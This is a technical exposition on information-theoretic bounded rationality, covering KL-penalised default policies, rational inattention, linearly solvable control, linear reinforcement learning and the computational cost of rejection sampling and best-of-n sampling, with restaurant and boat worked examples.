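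One can also reach this result from the single-decision model. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, ask which default gives the highest free energy on average across situations. For any policy and any default Q, the average divergence splits into two parts:

Σ P(s) KL(π(·|s)‖Q) = I(S;A) + KL(P‖Q).

The agent can reduce KL(P‖Q) to zero by using its own overall action frequencies as the default. Suppose the customer starts from even odds and picks the right dish 90% of the time, whoever is cooking. Her average divergence from that default is 0.368 nats. She orders soup on 74% of days, and 0.120 of those nats would disappear if her default were to order soup 74% of the time. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, therefore treat the default as one of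 the things a bounded agent optimises.

Lai and Gershman obtain the same rule for policy compression, their model of people who can carry only limited information from situation to action. Their logit rule adds ln P(a) to α times the reward, so the agent favours the actions it takes most often. The agent's capacity is fixed, and α takes the value that makes policy complexity equal to that capacity. Tishby and Polani derive a rule of this form for sequences of decisions, with future rewards and information costs in place of the immediate reward. Their default is the average policy over all situations, weighted equally.

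### Finding the default by alternation

The rule defines the policy in terms of P(a), which itself depends on the policy. The solution usually has no direct formula, but one can find it by alternating between two steps. The first step computes the tilted policy for each situation from the current default, starting with any default that gives every action some probability. The second works out how often that policy takes each action overall and makes this the new default. Each step maximises the free energy with either the policy or the default held fixed, so the free energy never falls. This is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, named after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who published versions of it for communication channels in 1972.

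The table follows the default probability of soup, starting from even odds.

| Round | α = 1 | α = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.875 |

Each round multiplies an action's default probability by the average, over situations, of exp(αU(a,s))/Z(s), where Z(s) is the denominator of the rule. When the process settles, this average must be 1 for every action still in use. An action that has dropped out can stay out only if its average is at most 1. With two dishes, the condition can be solved exactly, and the default probability of soup is

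(0.8e^α − 0.2) / (e^α − 1).

At α = ln 9 this is 7/8. The customer then orders soup on 98% of the head cook's days and, wrongly, on 44% of the stand-in's days. Overall, she gets the good dish 90% of the time.

Genewein and Braun say that the alternation converges to a unique maximum. Matějka and McKay show that several solutions can be equally good, for example when two actions have the same reward in every situation. The agent can then divide its choices between them in any proportion.

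### A threshold for paying attention

If α is below ln 4, or about 1.39, the formula gives a probability above 1, which is impossible. The best default is then to order soup every time, and the customer ignores who is cooking.

This is because when she orders each dish some of the time, she is right with probability e^α/(1 + e^α) whichever one she orders. At α = ln 9 this is 90%. At α = 1 it would be only 73%, which is less than the 80% chance that soup is right before she finds anything out. Even the best use of a small amount of attention adds no more than 1/ln 4, or 0.72, units of reward per nat. Below the threshold, a nat would have to add more than that to be worth acquiring.

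A fixed default that gives both dishes some probability has no such threshold. Suppose the default is 80% soup and 20% curry. At α = 0.1, the customer orders soup on 81.6% of the head cook's days and 78.4% of the stand-in's. This change is tiny, but some change occurs at any positive α. A small departure from the fixed default raises the reward in proportion to its size, while the KL divergence grows with the square of its size, so a small enough departure is always worthwhile. When the default is always soup, the penalty for starting to order curry on the right days grows in proportion to how often she does it, and may exceed the gain in reward.

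A decision-maker who ignores the situation can do better than one who responds to it. At α = 1, a customer with a uniform default orders differently depending on the cook and gets the good dish 73% of the time. With the optimised default, she orders the same way whoever is cooking and gets it 80% of the time.

The threshold also depends on there being a penalty on each nat of information. Sims's 2003 version instead gives the agent a fixed capacity, and any capacity above zero is worth using. With 0.01 nats, the customer could raise her success rate from 80% to about 80.7%. Raising the stakes would distinguish the two versions, as it does in a single decision, but here the reason is that only the agent penalized per nat would switch from ignoring the situation to attending to it.

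In the restaurant, the customer gradually starts ordering curry as α passes the threshold, but other problems produce a sudden switch. Genewein and Braun describe an agent facing two equally likely tasks. Each task has a specialised action worth 1 in that task and nothing in the other, and a compromise action is worth 0.7 in both. When α is large, the agent uses the specialised actions. When α falls to about 1.8, it switches to using only the compromise, and its expected reward drops from about 0.86 to 0.7. They describe this as abstraction, meaning that the agent treats different situations as the same.

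### What an optimised default predicts

When the default is optimised, behaviour in a situation depends on how often the situation occurs, which is not the case with a fixed default and a given α. The table shows the customer's choices at α = ln 9 as the stand-in's share of the days changes.

| Stand-in's share of days | Soup orders overall | Wrong dish on stand-in's days | Wrong dish on head cook's days | Right overall |
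|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% | 25% | 4% | 90% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 44% | 2% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Her overall success rate stays the same, but her mistakes become concentrated in the rare situation. With a uniform default, she would choose wrongly 10% of the time in each situation, however often it occurred.

An optimised default can also exclude options altogether, which the logit rule never does at finite α. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, show that rationally inattentive agents consider only a subset of the available options. The excluded options need not be bad. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a commuter can take a train worth 0.5 or one of two buses, each worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. Each bus is fast half the time, and their speeds have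 a correlation of −0.5, so one tends to be fast when the other is slow. At α = 2.5, the commuter never takes the train, although both buses are slow one time in eight, because finding out which bus is faster is more worthwhile than checking whether both are slow.

Adding the second, identical soup no longer changes the customer's chance of ordering curry either. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive agent who knows that two options are identical treats them as one. They also prove that making the payoffs of two options more alike, without changing either option's own odds of a good payoff, lowers the chance that the agent picks one or the other.

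Adding an option can make an agent choose an existing one more often. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and a second pays 1 in a situation that arises 20% of the time and nothing otherwise. At α = 2, the agent always takes the first option. Now add a third option, which pays 2 in the common situation and loses 2 in the rare one. Finding out which situation holds is now worth the attention, and in the rare one the agent takes the second option 99% of the time. Matějka and McKay point out that no random utility model, in which agents choose the option with the highest value after noise is added to each, can produce this effect.

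The model still rules out some behaviour. While the agent's beliefs about the environment stay the same, the relative odds of two actions depend only on the rewards of those actions and how often each is chosen overall. Those odds should therefore be the same in two situations that differ only in the reward of a third action. Matějka and McKay use this condition and a similar one to characterise the whole model, so an analyst can check the model without knowing the rewards.

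### What the agent has to know

Computing the best default requires knowing the frequency of every situation and the reward of every action in each. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, take the situation frequencies as given and note that the repeated calculations can be computationally demanding. Lai and Gershman call the algorithm intractable when there are many situations. Liu and Gershman describe the optimal default as an "oracle" because finding it requires knowing the optimal policy. An agent with all this knowledge has already done much of the work that its limitations were supposed to prevent. The theory counts the customer's effort in learning who is cooking today, but not the effort of working out the best way to find out, so the regress problem that arose for the choice of dish arises again for the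 choice of default.

One reply is that an agent can acquire its default by experience. If the customer keeps a running tally of her orders and uses it as her default, she carries out a slow version of the alternation. She does not need to know how often the stand-in works, because the days themselves supply the frequencies. She does still need to know what each dish is worth with each cook. Lai and Gershman's learning model covers this as well. After each action, the agent calculates

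αr − ln[π(a|s)/P(a)],

where r is the reward it received, and compares the result with a running estimate for that situation. If the result is higher, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action there. A reward therefore counts for less if the agent had to depart from its usual behaviour to get it.

A rough default may also be nearly as good as the best one. Liu and Gershman consider agents that sample actions in proportion to their average reward across situations. If the customer uses those proportions as her default, soup has a probability of 0.8. At α = ln 9, her free energy is then 0.816, compared with 0.820 for the optimal default and 0.732 for a uniform one, so she gets about 95% of the optimal default's benefit over the uniform one by knowing only the average reward of each dish. Average rewards are not guaranteed to work this well in general. In Genewein and Braun's example,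 they would favour the compromise action even when α is high enough that the agent should never use it.

Experience helps less when the environment changes. Suppose the customer, at α = 1, has settled on always ordering soup, and the two cooks then swap schedules. Her habit now gets her the good dish only 20% of the time. A running tally never gives curry a default probability of exactly zero, which would rule it out for good, but the probability may be so low that she takes a long time to return to it. An agent that reoptimised its default would switch to curry as soon as it learned of the new schedule, so behaviour just after such a change could show whether a default is calculated or learned.

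## Sequences of decisions and the cost of leaving a default course

Many decisions affect which decisions come next. In a maze, the value of turning left depends on the turn at the next junction, which depends on the one after that. Such problems are usually solved with the Bellman equation, which sets the value of each state (a situation the system can be in) equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, under the best action. Because the equation contains a maximum, solving it generally means searching through the actions at every state many times, but a KL penalty for leaving a default can remove the need for that search.

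### Steering a system that moves by itself

Emanuel Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, starts with a system that, when nobody controls it, moves from state s to state s′ with probability p(s′|s). These passive dynamics are the default. A controller may replace them with any transition probabilities u(s′|s), but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of u from p. Each state s also has a cost c(s), in units that make α equal to 1. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, point out that the problem would be trivial without the penalty, since the controller would always jump to the state with the lowest cost.

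A boat is approaching a fork in a river. If it drifts, it enters a dead end 90% of the time, at a cost of 2, and reaches the harbour 10% of the time, at no cost. The skipper can change these odds as she likes, at a cost of 1 per nat.

Let v(s) be the cost-to-go, the lowest expected total of costs and penalties from state s to the end. The Bellman equation is

v(s) = c(s) + min over u of Σ u(s′|s) { ln[u(s′|s)/p(s′|s)] + v(s′) }.

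Todorov, in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, substitutes z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which he calls the desirability of a state. Since v(s′) = −ln z(s′), the terms in braces combine into ln[u(s′|s) / (p(s′|s)z(s′))]. The products p(s′|s)z(s′) do not sum to 1, so he divides them by their sum, G(s) = Σ p(s′|s)z(s′). The sum to be minimised then becomes

KL(u ‖ pz/G) − ln G(s).

Only the KL divergence depends on u, so the best control makes it zero:

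u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / G(s).

This is the tilted policy, with −v(s′) as the reward for each destination. Putting it back into the Bellman equation gives v(s) = c(s) − ln G(s), or

z(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

The equation no longer contains a minimum, and each z is a weighted sum of other z's, so the problem is a set of linear equations. At a final state, z is the exponential of minus the final cost.

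For the boat, z is 1 at the harbour and exp(−2), or 0.135, at the dead end. At the fork, z is 0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.222, so the best control reaches the harbour with probability 0.1/0.222, or 45%.

| Control at the fork | Chance of harbour | Expected cost of dead end | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 10% | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Best control | 45% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| Always harbour | 100% | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

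With an earlier fork added, a drifting boat goes to the original fork half the time and into a canal with a toll of 1.6 the other half. If the boat only drifts, the canal is cheaper than the river, which costs 1.8 on average. But the skipper can steer again further down, which lowers the river's cost to 1.51. The equation accounts for this without any search. The canal's z is exp(−1.6), or 0.202, so she takes the river 52% of the time.

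Applying the equation repeatedly shows that z(s) is the average of exp(−total cost) over all the courses an uncontrolled system might follow, as Todorov (2014) explains in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*. One can therefore work out how to control the system by observing how it behaves without control. His Z-learning algorithm does this by keeping a running estimate of z for each state. In the larger of two simulated grids, it converged faster than Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for every action in every state.

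### Why the total departure matters

The expected sum of the KL penalties at each step equals a single KL divergence between the controlled and default courses. This is because the probability of a course is the product of its transition probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios at each step. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, start from this total and treat a whole course as one choice. The solution is therefore the tilted policy again, with courses in place of dishes.

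The additivity requirement also applies to sequences of decisions. Describing a single movement as two shorter ones leaves the total departure from the default unchanged but halves the average departure per step.

Small departures from the default at each step can add up to a large one. A coin that lands heads 57% of the time is only 0.01 nats from a fair coin. Over 1,000 flips the total is about 10 nats, and a fair coin would produce 570 or more heads only about once in 200,000 runs. To guarantee an outcome that has probability 1/1,000 under the default, an agent must depart by a total of at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many steps it takes. The total departure therefore limits how much an agent can raise the probability of a rare outcome, which matters most when the reward is wrong.

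A limit on each step also prevents an agent from concentrating its effort where it is most useful. Suppose the boat passes ten forks, but only the last one matters, and the boat drifts into the right channel there 10% of the time. With a limit of 0.1 nats per fork, the skipper can raise that chance to about 26%. With a limit of 1 nat for the whole trip, she can use all of it at the last fork and raise the chance to about 69%.

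If future costs and penalties are discounted, the summed penalties no longer equal the divergence between two distributions over courses, because later departures count less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a departure twenty steps ahead counts only 12% as much as one made now. Todorov's equation is linear for problems with a fixed end, a goal state or an average cost per step, but discounting makes it nonlinear.

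### What the linear method requires

The controller must be free to choose any transition probabilities, which few real controllers can do. A rudder, for example, may have only a few settings, each with uncertain results. Todorov approximates such problems by choosing passive dynamics and state costs so that each ordinary action has the right cost in the linear version. He says theoretical guarantees are hard to derive, but the approximation worked well in his examples. In a machine-repair problem, the resulting policy had a cost 1% higher than the optimal one, while a random policy's cost was 64% higher.

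As in a single decision, the controller can never use an option that has zero probability under the default. This constraint is useful when the default describes physics, since it stops the boat from jumping straight to the harbour. When the default describes habit, the same constraint excludes anything the agent has never done.

Even when the equations are linear, there can be too many to solve. Kappen and colleagues consider a controller that stacks blocks by moving them one at a time between neighbouring positions. Their exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for only four blocks and six positions. They used an approximate method for forty blocks and eight positions.

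### Noise and delayed choices

Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* shows the same simplification for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. The control cost in these systems is usually the square of the push applied, which is also a KL divergence. Over a short time h, a push u moves the average position by hu, while noise of strength ν spreads the position with variance hν. The divergence between the pushed and unpushed distributions is therefore hu²/(2ν). The equation is linear only if the control cost is low in directions with a lot of noise and high in directions with little. In a direction with no noise, any control would have infinite cost.

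Noise can make it best to postpone a choice. In one of Kappen's examples, a particle must pass through one of two narrow slits, at positions 1 and −1, while random disturbances push it sideways. At unit noise, if the particle is at position 0.5 with two time units left, the best control steers it back towards the middle, because the noise may carry it to either slit without any control effort. With half a unit left, the best control steers it towards the nearer slit. The change happens when one time unit remains. Without noise, it is best to steer towards the nearer slit from the start.

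Engineers call the method path-integral control because the solution is an average over uncontrolled paths. They can estimate this average by simulation, but the estimate is poor when almost every uncontrolled path fails. In another two-slit problem, Kappen simulated 100,000 uncontrolled paths and still had errors of up to about 6 in the cost-to-go. Guiding the simulated paths towards the slits, and correcting for the guidance, cut the largest error to about 0.1 with 100 paths per starting point. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Evangelos Theodorou and colleagues with pioneering the method in robot learning. Their applications included a walking robot dog.

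### Choosing actions instead of outcomes

In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent chooses actions and the environment determines what follows. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the KL penalty to the actions alone. If the agent knows how the environment works, the value of a state is

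V(s) = (1/α) ln Σ Q(a|s) exp(α[R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)]),

where Q(a|s) is the default policy, R(s,a) the expected reward, T(s′|s,a) the probability that action a leads to state s′, and γ the discount factor. This is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with the certainty equivalent of a single decision, which acts as a soft maximum. The equation is not linear in general, but one can solve it by starting from any guess and applying it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the values converge to a unique solution. Soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, learns values of this kind by trial and error.

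The soft Bellman equation and Todorov's method treat chance differently. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The soft Bellman equation averages over the outcomes before taking the exponential, so the action is worth 1. If the agent could influence the outcome, as Todorov's controller does, the same gamble would be worth ln[(1 + e²)/2], or about 1.43, at α = 1, because the agent could accept a penalty to make the larger reward more likely. Todorov's method therefore overvalues gambles when the agent can't control their outcomes.

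### Caution and trust at chance nodes

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, cover both versions with a decision tree in which every node has its own parameter. Some nodes represent the agent's choices, and others represent chance or another player's moves. The value of each node is the soft maximum of the values below it, calculated backwards from the end. Giving the agent and chance the same parameter gives Todorov's problem, while setting the parameter to zero at chance nodes gives an ordinary average.

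A negative parameter at a chance node makes the agent cautious, because it gives more weight to bad outcomes, while a positive parameter makes the agent trusting. At −1 the gamble between 0 and 2 is worth 0.57, and as the parameter falls further, the gamble's value approaches 0, the worst case. If the agent could have 0.8 for certain instead, it would refuse the gamble at −1 and accept it at 0 or 1. The same formula covers a player facing an opponent (negative parameter), a gambler facing fair dice (zero) and an agent that expects help (positive).

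Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with holes to avoid and some tiles whose effects the agent did not know. They varied the agent's α and the parameter for its beliefs about those tiles, setting the second to −400 for a cautious agent and 400 for a trusting one.

| Agent's α | Cautious about unknown tiles | Trusting about unknown tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wide corridor avoiding the unknown tiles | Wide corridor with unknown tiles |
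| 11 | Narrow corridor avoiding the unknown tiles | Narrow corridor with two unknown tiles |

At α = 3, the agent avoids the narrow corridors because its actions are random enough to send it into a hole. An agent that plans with the soft Bellman equation thus allows for its own future mistakes.

Ortega and colleagues use a negative parameter to explain the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer to bet on a box with a known mix of black and white balls over a box with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. The negative parameter makes an agent treat the unknown mix as if an opponent had chosen it, so the agent has the same preference. However, any tree can be converted into one with different non-zero parameters and adjusted rewards that produces the same behaviour, so calling an agent cautious is meaningful only if the rewards are already known. For example, one conversion turns a cautious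 agent that expects the worst into one that deliberately chooses badly and hopes the environment will produce a good outcome anyway.

### Planning from a stored default

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, use Todorov's equations as a model of the brain. They propose that it stores a map of where the default policy leads in the long run, which they call the default representation. With a set of final states as possible goals, the values of the other states satisfy

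exp(v/λ) = M P exp(r/λ),

where v now stands for value instead of cost, λ is 1/α, r lists the rewards at the goals, P holds the default probabilities of moving directly to each goal, and M is the stored map. M depends on the default and on the costs along the way, but not on the rewards at the goals. When those rewards change, the agent can reuse M and find its new plan with one matrix multiplication.

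A drifting boat that starts at the earlier fork ends in the dead end 45% of the time, in the harbour 5% and in the canal 50%. If someone dredges the dead end so that its cost falls to zero, the skipper can put the new cost into the same weighted sum and find that she should now take the river 83% of the time.

A rival model, the successor representation, also stores where a policy leads, but it values each state as if the agent will keep following that policy. If the stored policy is drifting, an agent using this model would choose the canal in the original problem, because the model ignores the option of steering at the later fork. An agent using linear reinforcement learning favours the river only slightly at α = 1, but chooses it 99.7% of the time at α = 5. Piray and Daw also simulated 100 trees with seven levels of choices and random costs, and found that linear reinforcement learning's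 average cost was close to the optimum, even with a uniform default.

Linear reinforcement learning can also reproduce replanning in animals. In a 1949 experiment by Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman, rats explored a maze with food in two end boxes and later received shocks in one of them. On their next run they avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shocks. The model does the same by changing one entry in r. A new wall requires a change to M, but the agent can add a correction for the affected places instead of rebuilding the whole map.

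If the default slowly follows the agent's choices, the model develops habits. Piray and Daw trained it for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal in one of four rooms, then moved the goal. When the new goal was in the same room, the trained default helped. When it was in another room, the agent often entered the old room first and did worse than an agent with a uniform default. These habits vary in strength, and a large enough reward can overcome them.

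Piray and Daw explain the effort of self-control in the same way. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and must name the ink colour. Reading the word is more practised. If its default probability is 0.8, always reading the word has a penalty of 0.22 nats, while always naming the ink has a penalty of 1.61 nats. With a reward of 2 for the correct answer and α = 1, the tilted policy names the ink 65% of the time, and doubling the reward raises this to 93%. In an earlier experiment with 20 people, the prospect of money likewise reduced Stroop errors. Piray and Daw say that the penalty makes planning easier and does not represent energy or any other resource that the brain uses up.

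The model also explains why a signal for food can influence an animal that does not want the food. When a light comes on that rats have learned to associate with a particular food, they favour the lever that delivers that food, even after eating their fill. In the model, the light shifts the default policy towards getting that food, and when the reward is zero, the policy is the same as the default.

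In all these comparisons, Piray and Daw chose the defaults and rewards for their simulations and compared the output with results that other researchers had already published. The matches show that the model can produce the patterns, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Piray and Daw also acknowledge that the habit, Stroop and food-signal effects follow from the KL penalty alone. An agent that never plans ahead could therefore show these effects too, and only the replanning results are evidence about the stored map.

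Recordings from grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, offer more direct support. The cells' firing patterns changed when walls forced rats to run back and forth along a hairpin path, but not when rats were trained to run the same path without walls. This would be expected if the cells represent a map based on a stable default, since a map based on the animal's current behaviour should change in both cases.

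The model works less well when the agent cannot control what happens. Piray and Daw first solve such problems as if the agent could choose every transition, and then pick the actions that come closest to that solution. This method works for a common laboratory task in which each action leads to its usual result 70% of the time. It fails when one option leads to a gain or loss of 10 with equal probability, whatever the agent does next. At α = 1 and even default odds, the model assigns that option a value of 9.3, although its average payoff is zero, and so ranks it above a better one. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make this mistake or take longer to decide because they fall back on slower planning. When they published the model, they knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

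## Whether information cost measures computation

A limited agent runs short of time, memory or energy, but the free energy penalizes how far its policy departs from the default, measured in nats. We can check whether larger departures require more computation by counting the steps needed by procedures that start from the default and move towards higher reward.

### Rejection sampling

Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent can follow the tilted policy without calculating it. The agent needs only one random draw from that policy, which it can get by rejection sampling. It draws an action x from its default policy Q and accepts it with probability exp(α(U(x) − U_max)), where U_max is the highest reward available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. Each try has probability Q(x) exp(α(U(x) − U_max)) of drawing and accepting x, which is proportional to the tilted policy.

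By default, the customer chooses soup 70% of the time, salad 20% and curry 10%, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At α = 1, she accepts curry every time she considers it, salad 37% of the time and soup 14% of the time. The probability that she accepts any given dish she considers is 0.7 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.268, so she considers 3.7 dishes on average.

In general, a try succeeds with probability Z exp(−αU_max), so the expected number of proposals is N = exp(αU_max)/Z. The tilted policy's free energy is (1/α) ln Z, which also equals its expected reward Ū minus 1/α times its KL divergence. Substituting for ln Z gives

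ln N = KL + α(U_max − Ū).

The logarithm of the search effort is therefore the KL divergence plus α times the shortfall from the maximum reward. In Ortega and colleagues' derivation, this sum is the full measure of deliberation. For the customer it is 0.34 + 0.98 = 1.32 nats. Using the KL divergence alone would give exp(0.34), or 1.4 proposals.

| α | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) | Expected proposals |
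|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| ∞ | 2.30 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The last two columns agree at both ends. In between, the KL divergence understates the number of proposals by a factor of up to 2.7.

On average, the search here takes at most ten draws, the expected wait for the best dish to come up. The shortfall from the maximum reward is therefore at most (ln 10)/α, and a large enough α makes it as small as desired. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ϵ-Optimality*, Braun and Ortega (2014) relate the model in this way to a simpler kind of satisficing, in which the agent accepts any action whose reward is within ε of the best.

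The number of options does not affect the search effort if the distribution of rewards stays the same. Ortega and colleagues simulated a search through a million policies with rewards between 0 and 1, most of them well below 1. By their formula, an agent with α = 10 inspects about 19 policies on average and gets an average reward of 0.89. The agent can also inspect many policies at once, which shortens the search but does not reduce the total work.

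Rejection sampling requires the agent to know the highest reward. If the customer wrongly believes that some dish is worth 3, she still follows the tilted policy but needs 10.1 proposals on average instead of 3.7. If she sets her target at only 1, she needs 1.8 but treats curry as no better than salad. This target corresponds to Simon's aspiration level, and the model does not specify how the agent sets it.

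### Rare actions

The expected number of proposals equals the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its default probability. For the customer, the largest ratio is curry's, 0.373/0.1. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it can stay small even when one ratio is very large.

Suppose a dish comes to her mind once in a million draws, and she values it enough to order it 5% of the time under her tilted policy. The KL divergence is only 0.49 nats, but rejection sampling takes 50,000 proposals on average. Almost all of this effort appears in the free energy as missed reward.

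The customer could save effort by accepting a worse approximation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a version of rejection sampling that caps the ratio. Lowering the cap reduces the number of samples needed but biases the result against the actions whose probability should rise the most. With a cap of 1,000, she needs about a thousand proposals but orders the rare dish only 0.1% of the time.

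Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask how many draws from one distribution an agent needs in order to pick one that approximates a draw from another. No event's probability may be wrong by more than ε. Apart from smaller factors, exp(KL/ε) draws are always enough, and some pairs of distributions require about that many. Halving ε therefore squares the number of draws in the worst case. Other pairs with the same KL divergence need far fewer draws, so the KL divergence does not determine the number.

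The chi-squared divergence is a better guide to computation than the KL divergence. It is the average ratio of new to default probability under the new policy, minus one. Block and Polyanskiy show that about χ²/ε draws are enough. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the same quantity to measure how well a default covers high-reward answers. The chi-squared divergence is 0.94 for the customer's original choice and about 2,500 for the rare dish, while the corresponding KL divergences are much closer, at 0.34 and 0.49.

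### Sampling from the top of the default

The KL divergence matches the search effort exactly when every action the agent still uses has the same ratio. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has this property. It ranks the actions by reward and samples from the top fraction q of the default, keeping the relative probabilities of those actions. Each ratio is 1/q, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q) and the search takes 1/q draws on average. Ortega and colleagues motivate their cost with the same kind of search, for a target set of known probability.

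If the customer samples from the top 30% of her default, she orders salad two-thirds of the time and curry otherwise. The table compares this with a tilted policy that has the same expected reward.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 30% | 1.33 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Tilted, α = 1.45 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 5.4 |

The tilted policy needs fewer nats than the quantilizer but more draws, so an agent trying to save draws would choose the quantilizer. Minimising information is therefore not the same as minimising effort, even in random search.

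### Best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, the agent draws n candidates from the default policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It does not need to know the highest possible reward or choose a value of α. Developers use this method with language models, drawing several responses to a prompt and returning the one that scores best. If the scores are faulty, extra draws may find responses that score well but are not better.

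The customer orders soup only if all n draws are soup, which has probability 0.7ⁿ. She orders curry if at least one draw is curry, which has probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With four draws, she orders soup 24% of the time, salad 42% and curry 34%.

Many papers on language models state that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the default equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound.

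| n | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound | Tilted policy with the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.81 | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| 64 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 3.17 | 2.29 |

The bound keeps growing with n, but the KL divergence cannot exceed 2.30 nats, the divergence of always choosing curry. Beirami and colleagues give a simpler case with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n misses the better answer with probability 1/2ⁿ, and its KL divergence stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates it draws. After the first few draws, each additional draw adds computation but moves the agent almost no further from its default policy.

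The formula is accurate when repeated candidates are unlikely, as with long passages of text. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a default probability above one in a million, the formula for n = 100 is off by less than 0.02 nats. For large n the formula gives close to ln n − 1, so when repeats are unlikely, the information cost does indicate how many candidates the agent has drawn, which is about 2.7 times exp(KL).

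For a fixed number of draws, taking the best one gives the highest expected reward. An agent limited to n draws should therefore use best-of-n, even though the tilted policy reaches the same reward with fewer nats. If the agent can stop at any time, rejection sampling matches the reward of best-of-8 with about 6.5 draws on average, but this requires knowing which reward to aim for.

### When best-of-n matches the tilted policy

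*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) changes the last step of the method. The agent picks one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(α × reward), instead of always taking the best. As n grows, the resulting policy approaches the tilted policy, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the customer at α = 1, the paper's bound on this divergence is 0.21 nats with four candidates and 0.009 with a hundred. The constant in the bound is again the chi-squared divergence, so a default that rarely produces good answers slows the convergence. Ordinary best-of-n has no such guarantee. In the paper's example with three outputs, it stays clearly short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n is around 50.

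Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when ordinary best-of-n and the tilted policy are the same. If rewards vary continuously, best-of-n multiplies the default probability of an output with reward r by a factor proportional to F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(r) is the chance that a default draw has a reward of r or less. The tilted policy multiplies it by a factor proportional to exp(αr). The two policies match exactly only if F is an exponential function up to the highest reward, so that the default's outputs cluster near the top and become exponentially rarer below it. A language model's outputs are discrete, so an exact match is impossible, but the policies can be close. In one family of examples with d equally likely outputs, the KL divergence between them falls as 1/d².

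The other result, from Balasundaram and Rameshwar, concerns long sequences in which each item depends only on the one before and the total reward is a sum over neighbouring pairs. If the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, the KL divergence per item between the two policies goes to zero. Earlier work had shown this for independent items. The total divergence can still grow, but more slowly than the length. Long texts would also need an impractical number of candidates. At 0.1 nats per item, a sequence of 100 items needs about 22,000 candidates, and one of 1,000 items needs more than 10⁴³.

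### Searching part by part

An agent that can judge each part of a sequence separately needs far fewer draws than one that must judge whole sequences. Suppose it wants 100 coin flips to come up heads 70% of the time instead of 50%. The KL divergence of this policy from 100 fair flips is 8.2 nats. The agent can produce the sequence one flip at a time by keeping every head and keeping each tail with probability 3/7. This takes an average of 1.4 draws per flip, or 140 in all.

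If the agent can only judge complete sequences, it has to flip 100 coins, look at the result, and start again if the result is not good enough. Finding one sequence with at least 70 heads takes about 25,000 attempts on average. Reproducing the whole policy exactly by rejection sampling would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ attempts.

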